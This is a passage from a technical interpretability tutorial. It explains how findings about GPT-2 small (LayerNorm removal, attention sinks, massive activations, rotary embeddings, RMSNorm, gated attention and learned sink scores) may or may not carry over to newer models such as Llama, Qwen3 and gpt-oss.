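How GPT-2 small regulates its confidence, how its massive activations form, and how much of its self-repair comes from LayerNorm have to be studied in the original model from the start. A circuit that moves information between tokens, like the one for IOI, is more likely to be similar in the original and LN-free models, but this has to be checked. In 2024, Heimersheim mentioned two ongoing research projects using the LN-free model. A year later, Baroni and colleagues still listed the search for sparse circuits in these models as future work.

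### Checking that the two models agree

The comparison needs three models: the original, a control fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact, and the LN-free version. Without the control, an analyst can't tell whether a difference comes from removing LayerNorm or from extra training. Baroni and colleagues released the control and the LN-free model on Hugging Face.

The LN-free model can load incorrectly in TransformerLens. The 2024 release keeps the LayerNorms for compatibility with software that expects them, but sets the small constant inside the square root to $10^{12}$. The divisor is then always about $10^6$, and the learned scale cancels it. TransformerLens overwrites that constant when it loads the model, so the divisor varies again and the output is useless. Comparing the logits from TransformerLens and Hugging Face on a few tokens before starting the analysis reveals the problem.

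The next step is to compare behaviour prompt by prompt, because two models can have the same average logit difference while succeeding on different prompts. Researchers can then patch all 144 heads in each model, using the same prompts and replacements, and compare the rankings. If the original shares nine of its ten most important heads with the control and eight with the LN-free model, removing LayerNorm has changed little beyond the effect of fine-tuning. If it shares nine with the control but only four with the LN-free model, the circuit has probably changed. Heads that matter in only one model are worth examining, since a backup head may have replaced another with the same role.

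Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a separate test because an SAE trained on the original model may reconstruct the LN-free model's activations poorly just because their norms have changed, even if the feature directions are the same. Rescaling the activations to their original average norm before encoding helps to show whether the change in norm is the cause. If reconstruction is still poor for the LN-free model but not for the control, the analyst should train a new SAE on the LN-free model and compare the two SAEs' features by their causal effects.

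If the models agree, the LN-free version is a convenient place to look for a circuit and work out what each part contributes. A claim about GPT-2 small still requires repeating the decisive interventions in the original model, with every LayerNorm recomputed.

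## Judging whether a result carries over to current models

Many findings about GPT-2 small depend on parts that newer language models have changed or dropped. The table compares GPT-2 small with four later open models: Llama from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, and gpt-oss from OpenAI.

| | GPT-2 small (2019) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Qwen3-4B (2025) | gpt-oss-20b (2025) | Qwen3-Next (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
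| Position | learned vector added to the embedding | rotary | rotary | rotary | rotary, in its softmax attention layers |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Attention biases | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Query-key normalization | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sink handling | sink at position 0 | sink at position 0, usually a BOS token | sink at position 0, no BOS token | learned sink score in each head | gate on attention output |

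Biases and query-key normalization can change between versions of one model family. Qwen3, for example, dropped the query, key and value biases used in Qwen2.5. It's therefore useful to check the configuration file of the exact model being studied. This is most useful for models released in 2026, because the studies of attention sinks published that year mostly examined older models.

### Rotary embeddings

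A rotary model adds no position vector to the token embedding. Each attention head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position:

$$q_i = R_i W_Q u_i, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K u_j, \qquad v_j = W_V u_j$$

The matrix $R_i$ splits the head's coordinates into pairs and rotates pair $m$ by the angle $i\,\theta_m$, with a different speed $\theta_m$ for each pair. In the dot product, the two rotations combine into one:

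$$q_i\cdot k_j = (W_Q u_i)^\top R_i^\top R_j\,(W_K u_j) = (W_Q u_i)^\top R_{j-i}\,(W_K u_j)$$

The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens rather than their absolute positions. If a pair of coordinates rotates by 0.1 radians per position, the angles at positions 10 and 7 differ by 0.3 radians, and so do the angles at positions 510 and 507. GPT-2 small has to learn a similar dependence on distance from its helix of position vectors.

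In a rotary model, the initial residual stream is just $W_E[t_i]$, so a token enters layer 0 as the same vector wherever it appears in the prompt. Adding the same number to every position index, including the first token's, leaves all the attention scores unchanged apart from rounding, so this version of the shift test is uninformative. Inserting filler is still informative because it gives heads more tokens to attend to.

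Position information can still enter the residual stream through the causal mask. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* explains this with an idealized head whose value vectors all have length 1 and whose pairwise dot products average $\alpha^2$. The expected squared length of the weighted average $c_i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c_i\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}^2$$

Position 0 attends only to itself, so the sum is 1 and the output has length 1. With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the output has length about 0.66 for a token that attends equally to four tokens, and about 0.51 for one that attends equally to 64. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of what distinguishes them. Measured lengths also fall with position. In Llama 3.1 8B with no BOS token, the length of the layer 0 attention output falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

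The model computes this positional signal from the text, so an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a row of a position-embedding table. The mean activation at each position is still worth calculating at every layer before attributing a direction to content.

### RMSNorm

The newer models in the table replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which in its basic form is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g\odot\frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2+\epsilon}$$

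where $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean or add a bias, but its divisor still depends on the whole residual stream. The main attribution problem therefore remains. In the earlier four-number example, every vector had a mean of zero, so RMSNorm would give exactly the same results as LayerNorm.

In a model that uses RMSNorm, software can still fold the learned scale $g$ into the next weight matrix. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, however, so software must not centre the weights that write to the residual stream, although this centring is harmless in GPT-2 small. For example, $(5, 1)$ and $(15, 11)$ differ only in their mean, and LayerNorm without its learned scale and bias turns both into $(1, -1)$. RMSNorm turns the first into about $(1.39, 0.28)$ and the second into about $(1.14, 0.84)$, so the mean affects what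 later blocks receive. Centring the unembedding over the vocabulary is still safe when the logits go straight into a softmax.

Query-key normalization adds two more divisions to each attention score. Qwen3 applies an RMSNorm to every query and key before rotating them, which gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{(g_q\odot q_i)^\top R_{j-i}\,(g_k\odot k_j)}{\mathrm{rms}(q_i)\,\mathrm{rms}(k_j)}$$

before the usual scaling by head width. Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors before rotation. An analyst who splits a score among earlier components has to freeze both divisors as well as the one in the block's input. The query's divisor is the same for every $j$, so it only makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter. The key's divisor varies between tokens and can change which one gets the most attention.

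### Sinks without GPT-2's parts

The sink circuit in GPT-2 small relies on the first position vector, early MLPs and the query biases. Llama 3.1 8B has no position vectors or query biases, but it has a strong sink.

A common measure of attention sinks is the sink rate, the share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 30%. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare position schemes in small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The sink rate was 33.1% with learned position vectors, 18.2% with rotary embeddings and 20.4% with no position scheme. Learned position vectors may strengthen a sink, but a model can form one without them.

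Attention sinks can also form without a BOS token. Qwen3-4B doesn't use one, yet 59.5% of its heads give position 0 more than 40% of their attention. Among heads from layer 16 on, the share is 75.4%. The sink becomes prominent after layer 7, where the norm at position 0 also jumps.

Removing the BOS token from models that normally use it shows that similar sinks can have different causes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, and it hardly changed from layer 2 on. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* attributes the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which hides the first token from later ones once the text is longer than the window. Mistral's sink seems to depend on the BOS embedding instead of the first position.

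Llama can recognise position 0 from its attention output, which is a single unmixed value vector. Early MLPs then amplify this signal into a large vector with a nearly fixed direction. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* examined how the MLPs do this in Llama 2 7B. They multiply two linear maps of the input together, after passing one through a smooth activation function. For the first token, that function changes its input very little, so a coordinate of the output is approximately

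$$\lambda\,(s\cdot u)^2$$

where $u$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is a large constant. Doubling the input's component along $s$ quadruples the output. Several coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together. The trigger is position again. More than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations at position 0 in each of the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, but rarely did so at later positions.

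GPT-2's MLPs don't have the elementwise product used in Llama-style gated MLPs, but massive activations can form without it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model trained with GELU MLPs instead still developed them, with a maximum of 3,369 compared with 3,818 in the standard version.

The large value also builds up at different rates in different models. In GPT-2 small, most of it comes from the layer 2 MLP, and in Llama 3.2 it appears suddenly in the layer 1 MLP. In Gemma 2 2B it grows gradually over all layers, possibly because Gemma normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Raising the large coordinate after normalization increased attention to the first token in all three models.

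Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate fell to zero in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B on text that repeats a single token with no separate BOS token in front. These models use rotary position embeddings, so on such text every value vector in layer 0 is the same, and so is every weighted average of them. The residual streams therefore stay identical across positions in every layer. In GPT-2 XL, the sink rate was still 62.3%, compared with 77.0% on natural text, because GPT-2's position vectors keep the first token distinct.

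### When sinks emerge in training

In Gu and colleagues' default run, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. It was weaker at low learning rates and disappeared when they used too little training data. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every training sequence, the sink moved to that token. A sink therefore doesn't have to form at position 0, though that is a convenient place for one.

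*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* varied which positions counted towards the loss. Training on positions 1 to 4,096 gave a sink rate of 46.0%. Excluding positions before 1,024 reduced it to 13.0%, and excluding those before 2,048 to 1.2%. Increasing the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 raised the rate only from 42.1% to 46.0%. This small increase doesn't necessarily conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that longer training contexts produced more sinks, because their models were much smaller and their shortest context was half as long.

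### Learned sink scores

The gpt-oss models give each head a learned number $s$ that competes with the tokens in the softmax. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes how the head discards the probability assigned to this score and doesn't renormalize the rest. If $z_{ij}$ is the scaled attention score, the remaining weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{z_{im}}}$$

Suppose 40 tokens each have a score of 0 and $s = 5$. Together they receive about 21% of the attention, and the remaining 79% contributes nothing to the output. If one token's score rises to 6, the total rises to about 75%. The head can therefore reduce its output without attending to the first token.

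Setting $s = 0$ gives softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Evan Miller proposed it in a 2023 blog post, *Attention is off by one*, which OpenAI cites in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Renormalizing the attention map of gpt-oss removes the information about how active each head is. In GPT-2 small, each head's value bias adds a constant vector, but in gpt-oss its contribution depends on the total attention weight on the tokens, which varies from query to query. Moving the value bias into the layer's output bias would therefore change gpt-oss.

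*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that gpt-oss has no attention sink on real tokens and no massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) instead hypothesizes that the model still relies on massive activations at the BOS token, because the sink score has no value vector and so a head can't use it to add a constant to the output.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues counts against that reasoning. They gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to this key, where the sink rate was 73.3%, compared with 0% at the first token, and massive activations disappeared. Validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 for the standard model. Their small models therefore didn't need a learned value vector. But the extra key's score depended on the query, while the score in gpt-oss is the same for all queries,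 so the disagreement needs a direct test on gpt-oss. A simple start would be to plot the norm and the attention at position 0 separately for each layer, because gpt-oss alternates full attention with local attention, which can't reach the first token from far away.

### Gated attention

Gated attention gives the model a direct way to switch a head off. The head computes its average as usual, then multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

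$$a_i = W_O\Big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(W_G u_i)\odot \sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j\Big)$$

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in models trained with gated attention on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Next adopted the design, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found weaker sinks in Qwen3-Next than in the other models it compared.

Experiments in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* support the idea that a sink works as a gate. Adding a separate gate for each head lowered the sink rate from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while perplexity stayed the same. Gates with fixed values left the sink rate above 41%, so the gate has to respond to the current activation. One gate shared by all heads at a token lowered the sink rate only to 31.2%, probably because it can't switch off one head while leaving another on.

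In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens did better on average across six benchmarks with gating than without. After 100 billion tokens, the gated model scored 61.56% with a sink rate of 2.4%, and the standard model scored 61.58% with a sink rate of 85.6%. The strong sink therefore didn't make the standard model noticeably worse on these benchmarks after the longer training.

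Gating lets the analyst use a head's gate to measure how strongly the head writes, instead of inferring it from attention to position 0. The attention map alone is still incomplete, because a head with a sharp pattern may have a gate near zero.

### One phenomenon or two?

In GPT-2 small, the attention sink and the massive activation occur at the same token, and researchers disagree about how closely the two are connected. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* argues that massive activations cause sinks and also make token representations less varied in the middle layers. Lowering the norm of the massive activation in trained models made representations more varied and generally weakened attention sinks, though the effect on sinks was less predictable.

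*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* treats them as separate phenomena that common architectures happen to link. Its evidence comes from Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with one change:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
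| Same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The model with the highest sink rate had one of the smallest maximum activations, and the model with the largest maximum activation had the lowest sink rate. When these models couldn't use massive activations, they learned another way to form sinks.

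The experiments don't explain why ordinary training produces both. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the sink causes the massive activation during training. If $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at a head's weighted average for token $t$, the gradient at the first token's value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_0}\mathcal L = \sum_t A_{t0}\,g_t$$

When many later tokens attend to position 0, their gradients add up there. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by roughly the size of its input. A first-token vector 30 times as long as other tokens' vectors therefore receives about a thirtieth of the gradient, which could protect it from disruptive updates.

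To test this, Chen and Yao multiplied each value vector by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, where $C$ is a constant learned for each head. This shrinks short vectors, such as those at the sink, but hardly affects long ones. It also shrinks the gradients that pass through the short vectors. In models with about 100 million and 300 million parameters, the sinks remained but the first token's norm fell clearly. The result supports their explanation, but they tested only small Llama-style models. GPT-2's LayerNorm also shrinks gradients when its input is large, so the same process could have occurred in GPT-2, but this hasn't been tested.

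The explanations are partly compatible, because a trained model may use a massive activation to maintain its sink even if the sink caused that activation to grow. Chen and Yao point out that reducing an activation after training often changes its direction as well as its size, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. The training experiments are stronger evidence that a sink can exist without a massive activation. An ordinary norm at position 0 therefore doesn't rule out a sink in a new model.

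### Does softmax attention need a sink?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task studied, a model must output zero at every position except a special trigger token, where it must output the average of the tokens so far, including the trigger but excluding the BOS token.

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head can output zero only if the vectors it averages are zero or cancel. Cancellation won't work reliably because token contents are random. The head also can't map all ordinary tokens to zero, because it needs their contents at the trigger. The remaining option is to attend to the BOS token and give it a value of zero. Ran-Milo shows that as the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its attention to the BOS token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position, with probability as close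 to 1 as desired.

The theorem shows that a sink can be necessary for a computation, and not just a side effect of training. For models with several layers, though, the proof guarantees a sink in only one layer and at one non-trigger position. It also assumes attention-only models that must keep the error small even on the worst input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that predicting natural text requires the widespread sinks in GPT-2 small.

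Attention doesn't need a sink if its weights don't have to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructs an attention layer with ReLU in place of softmax that solves the task exactly and gives the BOS token no weight. In language models, Gu and colleagues found that sigmoid attention had a sink rate of 30.2% when they normalized the weights to sum to 1, and 0.4% when they didn't. At 1 billion parameters, the unnormalized version had a sink rate of 2.5%, compared with 45.1% for softmax. Its validation loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07.

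The theorem doesn't imply that gpt-oss must have a sink on the first token, because the learned score lets the total weight on real tokens approach zero. It doesn't imply this for models with gated attention either, because the gate can set the output to zero after the averaging.

### Outlier coordinates and other optimizers

There is less evidence about which current models have outlier coordinates. The earlier experiments with small GPT-2 models linked them to the Adam optimizer, and those experiments are still the main evidence on other optimizers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained its models with AdamW, a version of Adam, and changing AdamW's settings alone moved the largest activation between 1,855 and 12,275. A difference between two released models could therefore come from training settings instead of the architecture.

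Some recent open models use Muon, an optimizer that makes the update to each weight matrix approximately orthogonal. Rotating the axes rotates a Muon update in the same way, so Muon shouldn't favour individual coordinates as Adam does. But developers usually train the embeddings and normalization scales with AdamW, and the learned scales still act on separate coordinates. It is unclear whether Muon-trained models have fewer outliers in practice.

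Outlier coordinates can also exist without massive activations at the first token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found coordinates in gpt-oss that are large for most tokens and inputs, which it calls residual sinks. It argues that they help the model by changing the RMSNorm divisor and so rescaling the other coordinates. Cosine similarities in gpt-oss therefore need the same check as in GPT-2 small, which is to calculate how much of each score comes from the top few coordinates.

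### Sorting a finding from GPT-2 small

A finding can combine a claim about what a model does with claims about how it does it and what a measurement means. These may not carry over together, so the analyst should test them separately:

1. Write down each claim on its own, including any interpretation of a plot or score.
2. Repeat the measurement in GPT-2 small with the relevant correction, such as excluding position 0 or recomputing LayerNorm. If the claim depended on the uncorrected measurement, it is a measurement artifact.
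3. List the parts that the proposed mechanism needs and disable them in GPT-2 small one at a time. If a part matters and the new model lacks it, the mechanism can't carry over unchanged.
4. Measure the behaviour in at least two newer models, including one without the suspected part. If it appears there, it is likely to recur in similar models, even though the cause may differ.
5. Repeat the interventions in the new model before claiming that it uses the same mechanism. Having the same parts isn't enough.

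Applied to the attention sink, the procedure separates four claims:

| Claim about GPT-2 small | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Many heads attend mainly to position 0. | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B do too. The sink is weak in Qwen3-Next, and gpt-oss has a learned alternative. | behaviour likely to recur in softmax models without gates or sink scores |
| Early MLPs amplify a signal that marks position 0. | Llama and Qwen models do this with a different kind of MLP. | likely to recur, but some designs prevent it |
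| The signal comes from the first position vector, and the resulting key matches the query bias. | Disabling either part weakens GPT-2's sink, and Llama has neither. | mechanism tied to parts |
| The first word matters because it gets the most attention. | The sink survives on random tokens, and the first value vector is short. | measurement artifact |

On the third claim, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the query biases account for only part of GPT-2 small's attention sink. Some of the sink's other sources might exist in models without biases.

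The last claim can also be wrong in newer models. Llama attention maps have the same bright first column, and it would be just as mistaken to read it as a sign of important content. An artifact can carry over whenever its cause does, so removing it from a GPT-2 analysis doesn't make the same measurement reliable in other models.

Results about previous-token heads would probably also carry over only in part. Attending to the previous token is useful in any language model, and rotary embeddings make it easy to implement. But GPT-2 small uses its position vectors to identify the previous token, and that mechanism can't exist in a model without them.

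In the fourth step, similar sink rates aren't enough to conclude that two models share a mechanism, as removing the BOS token from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 shows.
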